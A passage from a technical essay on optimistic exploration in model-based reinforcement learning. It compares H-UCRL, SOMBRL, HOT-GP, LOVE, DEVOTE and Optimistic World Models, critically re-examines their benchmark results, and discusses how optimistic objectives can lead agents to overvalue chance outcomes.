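Suppose the model predicts that a cart will roll to 0.3 metres, with an epistemic deviation of 0.1 metres, and β is 2. The planner may place the imagined cart anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 metres. If the margin stays the same for ten steps, the imagined cart can end up 2 metres beyond the mean prediction.

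UCRL2 has to search over policies and models together, which is hopeless for a neural network. With imaginary controls, the search becomes an ordinary planning problem with a few more controls, and any planner built for greedy agents can solve it. (If an opponent chose η instead, the same planner would be cautious.)

The imagined trajectories still include chance, as ω, but the planner averages over ω and can't choose its value. Suppose the agent has to learn the average payoff of the gamble that pays 10 or -10 with equal chance. After N tries with equal wins and losses, the estimated average is 0 and its epistemic deviation is 10/√N. With β = 2, the most favourable average is 20/√N, which drops to 5 after 16 tries. From then on, the agent prefers the safe action.

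This works only if σ leaves out the noise, because the spread of the gamble's payoffs never shrinks. In their experiments with ensembles, Curi and colleagues used the ensemble's whole predictive variance, which includes the noise that each network predicts, so the planner could steer some of the chance as well. The simulated machines in these experiments have little randomness, so this probably did little harm. For the same reason, the experiments hardly test whether H-UCRL resists lucky outcomes. (Whether any estimate of σ can be trusted to exclude chance is a separate problem.)

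H-UCRL has sublinear regret if its model is a suitable Gaussian process and its margins contain the true function. The margins have to hold only for single steps, which is much easier to achieve than reliable margins for whole trajectories. However, the regret bound contains a factor that compounds with every step of an episode. Even a factor of 1.1 would grow to more than 10¹⁶ over the 400 steps of the paper's pendulum task.

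### Adding ignorance to the reward

Imaginary controls become a burden when there are many state variables. A standard simulated humanoid has 67 state variables and 21 real controls, so H-UCRL would have to choose 88 numbers at every step. SOMBRL, the 2025 algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues that adds a bonus to the reward, leaves the mean prediction alone. In episode n it chooses the policy

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_n \lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = \mu_n(s_t,a_t) + \omega_t,$$

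where ‖σₙ‖ combines the epistemic deviations of all state variables into one number. As in H-UCRL, the planner averages over the noise.

A bonus for ignorance makes an agent optimistic about reward, even though an unfamiliar state may be worthless. The proof compares the return that the mean model predicts for a policy with the return the policy actually earns. They differ because the model mispredicts some next states, and σ limits the size of these errors. Sukhija and colleagues show that the gap is at most λₙ times the total ignorance along the imagined trajectory. The bonus therefore covers the largest possible underestimate, so every policy's total score is at least its true return.

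From there the argument runs much as it does for UCRL2. The chosen policy's regret in an episode is at most (2λₙ + λₙ²) times the ignorance it meets on the real trajectory, and adding up N episodes gives

$$R_N = O\!\left(\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

Here Γ_N, the maximum information gain, is the most the model could learn from N episodes. For the most common kind of Gaussian process, Γ_N grows as a power of log N, so regret is sublinear. With Gaussian noise, the dependence on the episode length T is T³, whereas H-UCRL's is exponential.

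The same rate, up to logarithmic factors, holds in two other settings. In one, the task has no fixed end and future rewards are discounted, and the agent runs episodes whose length grows logarithmically with the number of episodes. In the other, the agent never gets a reset, and it updates its policy only when the epistemic uncertainty it has encountered since the last update adds up to a set threshold.

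As with UCRL2, the guarantee is no guide to performance in practice. For the humanoid, the power of log N in Γ_N is 89. The proof also requires a huge bonus. If rewards and deviations are at most 1, with β = 1, 200 steps, four state variables and noise of 0.1, it requires λ = 6,000. In their own experiments with Gaussian processes, Sukhija and colleagues set λ to 10. (The required weight falls as the noise rises, because noise blurs the difference between the predicted and the true next state.)

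SOMBRL runs faster than H-UCRL, though. With Gaussian processes, it took 30 minutes on a pendulum task, compared with 90 for H-UCRL. On MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it took about 14 minutes, compared with about 32. H-UCRL also performed worse, which Sukhija and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of solving its planning problem, since both methods use the same kind of model.

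### Imagining states that go with high rewards

SOMBRL's bonus is the same whether or not the unfamiliar state could plausibly hold reward. H-UCRL aims at reward, but its imaginary controls push each state variable separately. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) argue in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* that this can produce "infeasible optimism", in which the agent plans for rewarding states that it can't reach. H-UCRL also assumes that the agent knows the reward function.

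Their algorithm, HOT-GP, learns the next state and the reward together, in one Gaussian process that records how they vary with each other. To imagine a step, it first draws a reward r̂ from the upper part of the predicted range, above a threshold percentile. It then computes the next state to expect given that reward. For a joint normal distribution this is

$$\mathbb{E}[s' \mid \hat r] = \mu_s + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s',r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,(\hat r - \mu_r),$$

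where μₛ and μᵣ are the mean predictions of the state and the reward.

Suppose a robot's model predicts a reward of 2 and associates each extra unit of reward with being 0.4 metres nearer a target. If HOT-GP draws a reward of 3, it simulates the robot 0.4 metres nearer the target than the mean prediction. A state variable that the model does not link to reward stays at its mean, however uncertain it is.

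Bayrooti and colleagues raise the threshold during training, from the 10th percentile to the 30th, 50th or 70th, because early reward estimates are unreliable. The average draw is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean at the 10th percentile and nearly 1.2 at the 70th. Their formula for the standard deviation leaves out the noise in single observations, so in principle the draw reflects only what the agent does not know, but none of their tasks has a random reward.

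In a simulated task where a robot has to visit as many valuable cells as it can, HOT-GP learned faster than H-UCRL, even when H-UCRL was given the true reward function. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest infeasible optimism as the reason. But their H-UCRL chose its imaginary controls by drawing five random values at each step and keeping the one with the highest immediate reward, instead of planning them, and β was only 0.01. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original algorithm. Better evidence for modeling state and reward jointly is that HOT-GP did worse when they removed the link between the two.

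HOT-GP did worse without that link. It also did worse when it simulated five steps at a time instead of one, because the model's errors accumulated. Optimism doesn't correct such errors, and planning optimistically with a bad model can make an agent perform worse.

### Ignorance about the long run

The bonuses so far concern a single step. What matters to the agent is ignorance about its eventual return, since a poorly understood fall may have no bearing on how to walk. In 2021, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, applied optimism to the return itself. Their agent, LOVE, learned from camera images with five world models, each with its own predictions of transitions, rewards and long-term value. Each model i gives a return Gᵢ for a policy, and the agent maximises

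$$\text{mean}(G_1,\dots,G_5) + \beta\,\text{s.d.}(G_1,\dots,G_5).$$

If all five models predict a low return for falling over, the agent gets no bonus for learning exactly how it falls. But the predicted returns come from simulated trajectories that are partly random, so chance may add to the differences between them.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, September 2026) describes an algorithm that doesn't use a world model. It starts with a fixed network that has random outputs and trains a second network to cancel them on every state and action in the data. The sum of the two networks' outputs serves as a novelty bonus, which is close to zero where the agent has been and stays large elsewhere. Because the second network's target is fixed, random rewards and transitions can't keep the bonus high for an action the agent has tried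 many times. Another network estimates how much novelty the agent can reach later, and the exploring policy maximises estimated return plus novelty.

The goal of this agent, DEVOTE, changes whenever it learns something. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that its networks gradually lost the ability to adapt, a problem that greedy agents largely avoid. In a maze without rewards, exploration stalled until the researchers began to move the exploring networks' weights slightly back towards random values at regular intervals.

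| Method | Optimistic about | Must estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-UCRL | The next state, within the model's margin of error | Mean and epistemic deviation of one-step predictions | One extra control for each state variable |
| SOMBRL | Any state and action the model knows little about | The same, plus a weight that puts ignorance on the scale of reward | An ensemble, which added about 10% to DreamerV3's training time |
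| HOT-GP | The reward, and the next state as far as it goes with the reward | The joint distribution of next state and reward | Slow fitting of a Gaussian process |
| LOVE | The long-term return | Five sets of transition, reward and value predictions | Training and simulating all five |
| DEVOTE | Novelty the agent can reach later | Values and novelty, but no world model | Much more real experience: 40 million steps on its control tasks |

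### When actions cost something

The clearest evidence for optimism comes from tasks that penalize effort. Curi and colleagues tested a motorized pendulum that starts hanging down. The agent gets a reward only near the top, and must build up several swings to get there. Without a penalty for using the motor, greedy planning, posterior sampling and H-UCRL all learned the task. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy agent succeeded only in some runs. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, and the greedy agent left the motor off.

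An agent that averages over its plausible models may decide that doing nothing is best. Suppose a swing carries an effort penalty of 10 and would earn 100 if it reached the top, but only one in twenty plausible models predicts that it will. The average reward is 5, so after the penalty the swing appears to lose 5. The penalty also discourages the random movement that might otherwise have revealed by accident whether the swing works. An optimistic agent plans with the favourable model, expects to gain 90, and learns from the attempt even if it fails.

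Posterior sampling sometimes draws a favourable model, so it should have worked. Its failure surprised Curi and colleagues, who ran tests to explain it. They found that the ensemble's uncertainty hadn't collapsed and that adding more networks helped very little. With 20, 50 or 100 networks, the agent found the swing in one run out of five at a penalty of 0.1, and never at 0.2.

The most revealing test used models saved during H-UCRL training. After the first episode, H-UCRL's planner always found an imagined route to the top, but none of the policies optimised separately for each of the five networks reached it. H-UCRL can follow one network's favourable prediction at one step and another's at the next, while posterior sampling must use one network for the whole episode. An ensemble with one member for every possible sequence of choices among five networks over ten steps would need nearly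 ten million members.

H-UCRL therefore succeeded by planning trajectories that no single network in its ensemble supported, which is close to what Bayrooti and colleagues criticise as infeasible optimism. On the pendulum, the combined predictions led towards behaviour the agent could achieve, and within a few episodes the planned and real trajectories matched. The experiment is evidence that small ensembles are a poor substitute for the agent's full beliefs, but it is not evidence against posterior sampling with accurate beliefs.

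Sukhija and colleagues later found the same weakness in greedy agents. They added penalties for actions to two tasks that DreamerV3 learns from images, balancing a pole on a cart and spinning an object with a finger. DreamerV3 failed at both, while the version with SOMBRL's bonus achieved much higher returns.

Optimism can also direct exploration toward the wrong part of the reward. Bayrooti and colleagues tested a robot arm that is rewarded only near its target and penalized for large movements. At every penalty level, HOT-GP learned much faster than a standard model-based agent with an ensemble, and faster than an optimistic version of that agent. With a mild penalty, the more optimistic versions of HOT-GP did slightly better. With heavier penalties, which made up as much as half of the total reward, all versions spent much of their exploration learning about the penalty, and extra optimism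 made little difference.

### Sparse rewards and distant goals

If the agent gets no reward until it has nearly succeeded, a greedy planner has no reward to plan toward. Sukhija and colleagues showed this on a real remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking position. They started from an existing greedy agent whose model includes a rough physical simulation, and made the reward sparser by narrowing the zone around the target where the car earns it. In simulation, the greedy and optimistic agents did equally well with the original reward. As the zone narrowed, the greedy agent did worse than the optimistic one, and in the hardest version it failed completely.

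On the real car, the optimistic agent learned the manoeuvre within 20 episodes. The greedy agent succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay at the starting position. The bonus weight fell linearly from 0.5 to zero by the tenth episode, so the optimistic agent was optimistic for only the first half of its training. Five attempts is a small sample, but the result agrees with the simulations. Sukhija and colleagues believe this is the first demonstration of optimistic exploration in deep model-based learning on real hardware.

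The results on standard benchmarks follow the same pattern. On MountainCar and a sparse pole-balancing task, the optimistic agent succeeded and two greedy agents failed. One of the greedy agents also had an ensemble and averaged over it, so the ensemble alone doesn't explain the difference. In the Atari game Venture, where rewards are rare, DreamerV3 scored nothing, but the optimistic version scored points.

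The ensemble can account for much of the gain elsewhere. Seyde and colleagues compared LOVE with the same agent without optimism (β = 0) and with Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3 with a single world model. On four tasks with sparse rewards, Dreamer scored 46% lower than LOVE on average, but LOVE without optimism scored only 11% lower. Averaging over five models had already removed many of the errors that a policy could exploit.

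Optimism helped most when the agent started far from any reward. On a sparse-reward task in which a cart has to swing up a pole, LOVE scored 631 and its greedy version scored 192. On a sparse-reward pendulum task, they scored 641 and 639. Optimism made little difference there because the pendulum starts each episode in a random position, and it starts near the top often enough for the agent to find the reward without deliberately exploring.

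Whether optimism helps also depends on the length and complexity of the route. Bayrooti and colleagues tested agents in two mazes that give a reward only at the goal. In a simple U-shaped maze, greedy planning did as well as HOT-GP. In a larger maze with several dead ends, the greedy agent learned nothing useful, and the most optimistic version of HOT-GP did best.

A frequent reward can also trap an agent if it leads to the wrong place. Diaz-Bone and colleagues used a four-legged robot rewarded for moving towards a goal behind a wall, and an arm rewarded for lifting an object but given no hint of where to put it. In both tasks, the agent learns a useful skill from the reward and then gets stuck. DEVOTE reached the real goals sooner than the other agents, including one that used SOMBRL's bonus. However, that agent didn't train its policy on imagined trajectories, so it lacked much of the benefit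 of a world model.

### Where greedy planning is enough

Curi and colleagues found no gain from optimism on two robot-arm tasks, reaching for a point and pushing an object. In both, the reward rises smoothly as the arm or the object approaches its target, so the agent can learn which way to go from almost any movement. When they changed the reaching task to give a reward only near the target, H-UCRL outperformed the alternatives, especially with higher penalties. The arm and its dynamics were the same, so the difference must come from the change in reward.

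The evidence on the pushing task is less settled. Bayrooti and colleagues found that HOT-GP learned it faster than greedy planning. Their agents had to learn the reward function, which Curi and colleagues' agents already knew, so they may have had more to learn through optimistic exploration.

Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is a partial exception to the pattern. It rewards speed frequently, yet H-UCRL learned it faster than the greedy agent even with no penalty on actions. HOT-GP needed 250,000 steps to match the final score that a standard agent without a world model reached after 3 million. Most of that reduction probably comes from having a model at all. Bayrooti and colleagues also found that agents that merely accounted for the model's uncertainty beat the greedy one, and they attributed this to hard-to-predict dynamics.

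With DreamerV3, SOMBRL's bonus made little difference on most tasks. The agent with the bonus learned more slowly than plain DreamerV3 on two tasks, the harder versions of reaching and of turning an object with a finger. Sukhija and colleagues think a smaller bonus would have been enough there. They had used the same starting weight for the bonus on every task and adjusted it automatically in the same way, and the agent kept visiting unfamiliar states when it could already have been improving at the task.

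## World models trained to expect good outcomes

Unlike H-UCRL and SOMBRL, Mete and colleagues' Optimistic World Models method doesn't need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. It uses a single world model and adds one term to the training loss, which makes the model's imagined transitions slightly more favourable than the data alone would suggest. The actor then learns in this optimistic model and seeks the rewards it contains.

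They built two agents this way. Optimistic DreamerV3 adds only the extra term to DreamerV3. Optimistic STORM likewise adds it to STORM, an agent whose world model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

### Training the model like a policy

The method applies RBMLE's score to a neural network. The score is the fit to the data plus α times the predicted return. To raise it, the agent has to compute how a small change in the network's weights φ would change the return of imagined trajectories.

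The probability of an imagined trajectory τ is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the model's probability for each next state. Only the last kind depends on φ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so if R(τ) is the trajectory's return,

$$\nabla_\phi J(p_\phi,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{h}\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\right].$$

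The agent can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over a batch of imagined trajectories. The formula is the same as the policy gradient, a standard way to train an actor, except that it uses the model's probability of the next state instead of the policy's probability of the action. Training with it therefore makes a next state more probable if a high return followed it, as the policy gradient does for actions.

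Raw returns would make the estimate very noisy. If all returns are positive, for example, every sampled transition gets a push upwards, and the better ones stand out only after many samples. Mete and colleagues therefore use the advantage, as DreamerV3's actor does:

$$A_\ell = \frac{G_\ell - V(s_\ell)}{\max(1,S)}.$$

G is the imagined return from step ℓ onwards, V is the critic's estimate of the average return from that state, and S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Subtracting V leaves the average gradient unchanged, because V(s) is the same whichever next state the model draws. The complete extra loss, which the agent minimises together with the usual ones, is

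$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} = -\alpha\sum_\ell A_\ell \log p_\phi(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\;-\;\eta\sum_\ell H\!\left(p_\phi(\cdot\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)\right).$$

Suppose the gamble pays 10 or -10 and the critic correctly values it at 0. If the model samples 10, the advantage is positive and the loss makes 10 more probable. If it samples -10, the advantage is negative and the loss makes -10 less probable, so both samples shift the prediction toward winning. DreamerV3's ordinary dynamics loss counteracts this by penalising predictions that disagree with the stored transitions.

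H in the second term is the entropy, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many next states and zero when it puts all its probability on one. Without this term, the first term could push the model to predict only the best outcome it has generated, and it would then never generate any other. Actors have the same problem, and an entropy term is the remedy there too. In Mete and colleagues' tests, removing the entropy term hurt performance on a sparse-reward task in which a cart has to swing up a pole, but raising η to 0.03 stopped the agent from learning at all.

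The balance between the two terms differs a lot between the agents. Both use α = 0.0001, but η is 0.000003 in Optimistic DreamerV3 and 0.0003 in Optimistic STORM. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes whose scaled returns differ by 1, and the agent has no data on it. The two terms then balance when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\alpha}{\eta},$$

where p is the predicted chance of the better outcome. That is about 58% with STORM's settings and practically 100% with DreamerV3's.

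The new loss differs from the RBMLE that Kumar and Becker analysed. Their reward term uses the best policy for each candidate model, so a model gets credit for a reward that the agent isn't currently pursuing. The new loss uses the current policy, so an action that the actor no longer takes in imagination gets no tilt, and the agent still depends on the actor's randomness to keep trying such actions. Mete and colleagues also hold α constant, whereas the convergence proof needs it to shrink to zero, and they leave open whether the gradient version converges.

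The loss also works only if the model imagines some reward. If every imagined trajectory has the same return, the advantages are close to zero and the loss doesn't tilt the model toward any of them. SOMBRL's bonus still sends the agent somewhere new in that situation. The Atari game Freeway may be an example of this problem. Its chicken scores only when it gets all the way across a busy road, and DreamerV3 and Optimistic DreamerV3 both scored zero.

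### Results on games and control tasks

In Atari100K, the agent gets about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human reference player. Optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.68%, compared with 97.45% for DreamerV3. The gap was much smaller between Optimistic STORM, at 80.68%, and STORM, at 75.90%.

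Mete and colleagues also ran DreamerV3 and its optimistic version for 40 million steps on two games known for hard exploration. In Private Eye, the optimistic agent earned nearly twice DreamerV3's average return. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 sooner.

The control tasks come from the DeepMind Control suite, where the best possible score is 1,000. Each task has two versions, one that gives the agent positions and speeds as numbers and one that gives it only camera images.

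| Sparse-reward task | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a two-link arm, from numbers | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| Swing up a two-link arm, from images | 14.2 | 38.6 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart, from numbers | 664.2 | 747.1 |
| Swing up a pole on a cart, from images | 751.7 | 795.5 |

The arm's score rose fourfold in one version and nearly threefold in the other, but both agents were still close to failing. On the cart, the median run with numerical inputs improved only from 762 to 784, so most of the gain in the average came from fewer bad runs. In theory, optimism should help on these tasks, and all four results show an improvement. Over the whole suite, the optimistic agent had the higher average on 14 of 19 tasks with numerical inputs and 10 of 19 with images.

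The extra computation is modest. On one graphics card, training on Ms. Pac-Man took 138 minutes with the optimistic version of DreamerV3 and 115 with the original. For STORM, the times were 178 and 170 minutes.

### Two games make the average

Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for almost all of the 55-point gain in average human-normalised score on Atari100K. With optimism, the score rose from 629% to 1,425% in Krull and from 219% to 817% in Up N Down. Divided by 26 games, those increases add 30.6 and 23.0 points to the average, or about 54 of the 55 points. Over the other 24 games, the average is 72.0% with optimism and 70.2% without.

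The optimistic agent did better in 14 games, did worse in 11, and tied in Freeway. If coin flips decided the 25 games that weren't ties, the optimistic agent would win at least 14 of them about a third of the time. Both agents have a median score of about 23% across the games.

In Krull, the mean score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215. The middle six of the ten runs averaged 7,213, so the best two must have averaged at least 55,000. Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 scored 69,858 in Krull after 500 times as much play, so these two runs may have found very early a way of playing that DreamerV3 usually finds late. An exploration method should produce such early discoveries, but two runs out of ten are not enough to show that the optimistic loss was responsible.

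The gain in Up N Down is more convincing because the median rose as well, from 14,185 to 51,325. However, the baseline was weak, since DreamerV3 averaged 24,954 in Mete and colleagues' own runs, compared with the 46,910 that Hafner and colleagues had published.

The same problem affects the whole comparison. Hafner and colleagues reported a mean of 125% and a median of 49% for DreamerV3 on this benchmark, well above the re-run baseline's 97.45% and 23%. Their plain DreamerV3 scored 3,238 in Private Eye, against 1,676 for the optimistic version. Published figures for STORM vary even more. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) lists its mean as 94.7%, *Simulus* (2025) as 122.2% and *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024) as 126.7%. Mete and colleagues' figure of 75.90% is 51 points below the highest of these, a gap nearly as large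 as the main gain they reported from optimism. They were still right to run both agents afresh, since this avoids differences in code and settings between laboratories, but it means that variation between runs matters a great deal.

For the STORM pair, Krull alone contributes 5.1 points to an overall gain of 4.8, so the other 25 games combined show a slight loss. The gain in Freeway similarly comes from a single run. Optimistic STORM averaged 6.38 there and plain STORM scored zero, but optimistic STORM's median and the mean of its middle runs were both zero. With five runs, this is possible only if one scored about 32 and the other four scored zero.

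The average also hides the results that matter most to the argument. The optimistic agent's mean score in Private Eye nearly doubled, from 894 to 1,676, although the median run scored 100 with and without optimism. Because the human reference score is 69,571, the increase in the mean added only 0.04 points to the average over all games. I would put more weight on the four sparse control results than on the Atari average because, although those gains are small, they appeared where the theory predicted.

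### What the loss does to a gamble

The extra loss favours any next state that led to a good imagined return, whether the uncertainty about that state comes from a lack of data or from randomness in the environment. Only the data term can correct this bias, and how much it does so depends on its strength relative to the extra loss.

A one-step illustration gives an idea. Suppose the current policy takes a gamble whose two payoffs differ by D. Tries of the gamble make up a share w of the stored data, and the agent won a fraction q of them. Leaving out the entropy term, the model picks the chance of winning p that maximises

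$$\alpha D p + w\left[q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p - q = \frac{\alpha D\,p(1-p)}{w}.$$

The left side is the model's error. It grows with α and the size of the stakes, and shrinks as the gamble's share of the data rises. For the gamble that pays 10 or -10 at even odds, D is 20 and q is 0.5. The results below use these values and Mete and colleagues' α of 0.0001.

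| Gamble's share of the data | α/w | Fitted chance of winning | Believed value (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.81 | 6.2 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.98 | 9.5 |

The tilt is larger where data are scarce, as the designers intend. But it depends on the gamble's share of the data, not the number of tries, and a constant α never removes the error. If the gamble stays at 0.1% of the data, the model will still put the chance of winning at 0.81 after a million tries, half of them wins.

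The safe action averages 5, so a policy that already takes the gamble will keep taking it while p is above three quarters, that is, while w is below 15α, or 0.15% of the data. Full RBMLE would switch to the safe action sooner, at about 6α, because it also includes models under which the safe action is best, while the gradient follows only the current policy. The damage is limited here because taking the gamble raises its share of the data. An agent facing many different rare gambles could lose more.

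The illustration leaves out that a neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so data about one action also change its predictions for others. Two details of DreamerV3 also matter, and they have opposite effects. The first is that it scales the advantage. If the policy always takes the gamble, the spread of returns S is 20, and dividing by S reduces D from 20 to 1. A gamble that makes up 0.1% of the data then gets a fitted chance of 0.525 instead of 0.81.

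The second is that DreamerV3 ignores small prediction errors. It switches off the dynamics loss for any transition that the model already predicts to within 1 nat, a unit of surprise, so that training can concentrate on other things. Any outcome that the model gave a probability of at least 37% is within that limit. If the gamble's result is the only unpredictable part of the transition, any predicted chance of winning between 37% and 63% therefore adds no dynamics loss. In plain DreamerV3 the prediction can sit anywhere in that band. The optimistic loss steadily pushes it towards the top, however much data the agent has, and at 63% the gamble appears to be worth 2.6. That is still less than the safe action is worth here, but the agent would choose the gamble over a safe action worth 2.

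### How much chance the benchmarks contain

None of this would show up in an environment without gambles. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the standard Atari simulator is deterministic and starts each game in the same state, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. They proposed "sticky actions", in which the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Hafner and colleagues used sticky actions for their benchmark of 57 Atari games but kept the Atari100K environments as first introduced.

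In a deterministic game, an outcome looks random to the agent only because of something it hasn't learned or can't see. The agent can often reproduce a result that looks lucky, so a bias towards good outcomes rarely leads it to rely on real chance. Atari100K is therefore a fair test of whether the optimistic loss helps exploration, but a very poor test of whether it rewards luck.

In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) added randomness to four Atari games and trained DreamerV3 and STORM on them. In one version of Breakout, a ball that hits a block has a 25% chance of bouncing back without destroying it or scoring. Performance fell to 15% of its level in the ordinary game. In a version of Bank Heist, the player has a 0.1% chance at each step of landing in a different city. They repeated one action for 1,000 steps in the original and altered games and compared how much the states varied.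 The true variance was about 300 higher in the altered game, but the variance predicted by the two world models rose by less than 0.02.

This is weak evidence, because only about one such jump should occur in 1,000 steps. If world models do represent chance this poorly, it isn't obvious whether that would reduce or increase optimism. The tilt in the formula is proportional to p(1-p), so it is small when a model is nearly certain of one outcome. But a model that can't represent chance may treat one lucky result as what normally happens.

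High scores can also hide the problem. In Bank Heist, DreamerV3 learned to stay near the city gates and rob the nearest banks, which avoided most of the added randomness. Barsainyan and colleagues consider this a shortcut rather than evidence that the agent can handle uncertainty.

They tested only the plain agents, so an obvious next step is to run the optimistic versions on the same games. Another existing test is BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. It includes Deep Sea, in which the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach a reward, and a version with random outcomes. Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 scored 0 on both, while an agent that explores with an ensemble scored 1.00 on Deep Sea and 0.90 on the random version, out of 1. If an optimistic DreamerV3 solved Deep Sea but failed the random version, it would show the weakness that the formula predicts.

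### Optimism with a correction

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, arrived at optimistic models from a different problem. Most agents train the model to be accurate and the policy to earn reward, and a more accurate model doesn't always lead to a better policy. They wanted a single objective for both. Theirs is the return that the policy earns in the learned model q, but with the reward at each step changed to

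$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

where p is the real environment, γ is the discount factor and all rewards are positive. The middle term lowers the reward for any transition that the model makes more probable than it really is. The agent can't calculate that term directly, so it trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones and uses the classifier's odds instead.

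Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, for any model, this objective never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected return. They also showed that the model that maximises it is optimistic, giving each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return.

The gamble shows how both can be true. Add 11 to every payoff to make them positive, so that the gamble pays 21 or 1, with an average of 11, and the safe action averages 16. In one step, the best model gives a win a probability of 21/22, or about 95%. With ordinary rewards, the gamble would then seem to be worth 20.1. The correction changes the score for a win to

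$$\log 21 + \log\frac{1/2}{21/22} = \log 11,$$

and the score for a loss also comes out as log 11. That is exactly the logarithm of the gamble's true average, so the agent correctly prefers the safe action. Eysenbach and colleagues accept an optimistic model for this reason, and because they expected the optimism to speed up learning.

They tested the second idea in a 10 × 10 grid with a reward at one goal and random noise that could push the agent to any neighbouring square with equal probability. The learned model skewed this noise towards the goal. The agent learned faster than one that trained on a perfect model of the grid, even though the optimism was only about chance. This is probably because the skewed noise helped the agent reach the goal more often in imagined runs, which gave it more successes to learn from. The false belief did no harm because heading for the goal is the best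 move whether or not the noise helps. Misplaced optimism about luck becomes harmful when the agent has to choose between options that depend on luck to different degrees.

Another experiment tested that choice with two states. One gave slightly more reward, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time, so the calmer state was better on average. The agent trained with the full objective chose the calmer state. An agent trained with VMBPO, an earlier method that also trains the model and policy together but leaves out the logarithm of the reward, chose the windy state and received less reward.

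However, the correction penalises the policy for going where the model is wrong, which is often where exploration is useful. It hurt performance on simulated robots, so Eysenbach and colleagues dropped it from the policy's reward in those experiments and kept the optimistic model. This practical version roughly matched a standard model-based agent on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks, though they attribute the manipulation gains mainly to a more accurate model. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it.

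Without the correction, the guarantee no longer applies, and an agent facing the gamble above would compare 20.1 with about 16.1 and choose the gamble. Optimistic World Models also lacks this correction and relies on a small α to keep the model accurate.

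## The objection that optimistic agents pay for luck

A high return can follow an action because the action is good or because of luck. An agent that favours good outcomes without distinguishing these causes credits the action either way, and so acts as if it could control luck. An agent trained with the extra loss from Optimistic World Models runs this risk.

The objection is most exact in control as inference, a theory in which an agent plans by assuming that everything went well and inferring from that what it probably did.

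### Success as evidence

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives every time step an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether the step was a success. The probability of success is proportional to e^(λr), so it rises exponentially with the reward r, and λ sets how steeply. If every step succeeded, Bayes' rule gives a trajectory τ the probability

$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \;\propto\; \left[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right] e^{\lambda(r_1+\cdots+r_T)}.$$

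The bracketed term is the probability of the states given the actions, which are all equally probable before the conditioning. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, this term is 1 for possible trajectories and 0 for the rest. The most probable trajectory is then the one with the highest return, so inferring what the agent probably did is a sound way to plan.

In a random environment, success is also evidence about what happened after the action. The probability of the next state changes to

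$$p(s'\mid s,a,\text{success}) \;\propto\; p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\lambda V(s')},$$

where V(s′) is the value of that state, worked out in the same way. Good next states become more probable than they really are.

Suppose λ = 0.124 and the probabilities are scaled so that a reward of 10 always counts as a success. An agent tries two actions 2,000 times each: a gamble that pays 10 or -10, and a safe action that pays 6 or 4. All 1,000 winning gambles count as successes, and so do 84 of the 1,000 losing ones. Of the safe tries, 609 of those that paid 6 count, and so do 475 of those that paid 4. The agent won 92% of the gambles that count as successes, but only half of all its gambles. Each action has about 1,084 successes, so an agent that chooses by how often it took each action in the successful runs has no reason to prefer the safe one.

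The problem comes from the exponential that converts rewards into chances of success. Compared with a sure 5, a reward of 10 raises the chance of success by 0.46, and a reward of -10 lowers it by 0.45. A gain of 5 therefore makes up for an equally likely loss of 15. If the user cares only about whether some event happens, there are no amounts to exaggerate, and for a single choice the action that succeeds most often is the best one. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) replace rewards with the probabilities of such events. They too warn that the standard version of the inference, with a reward at every step, is optimistic about random transitions and seeks risk.

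### The price of the gamble

The same calculation gives each action a value. If R is the return that follows action a, the value is

$$U_\lambda(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda R}\right].$$

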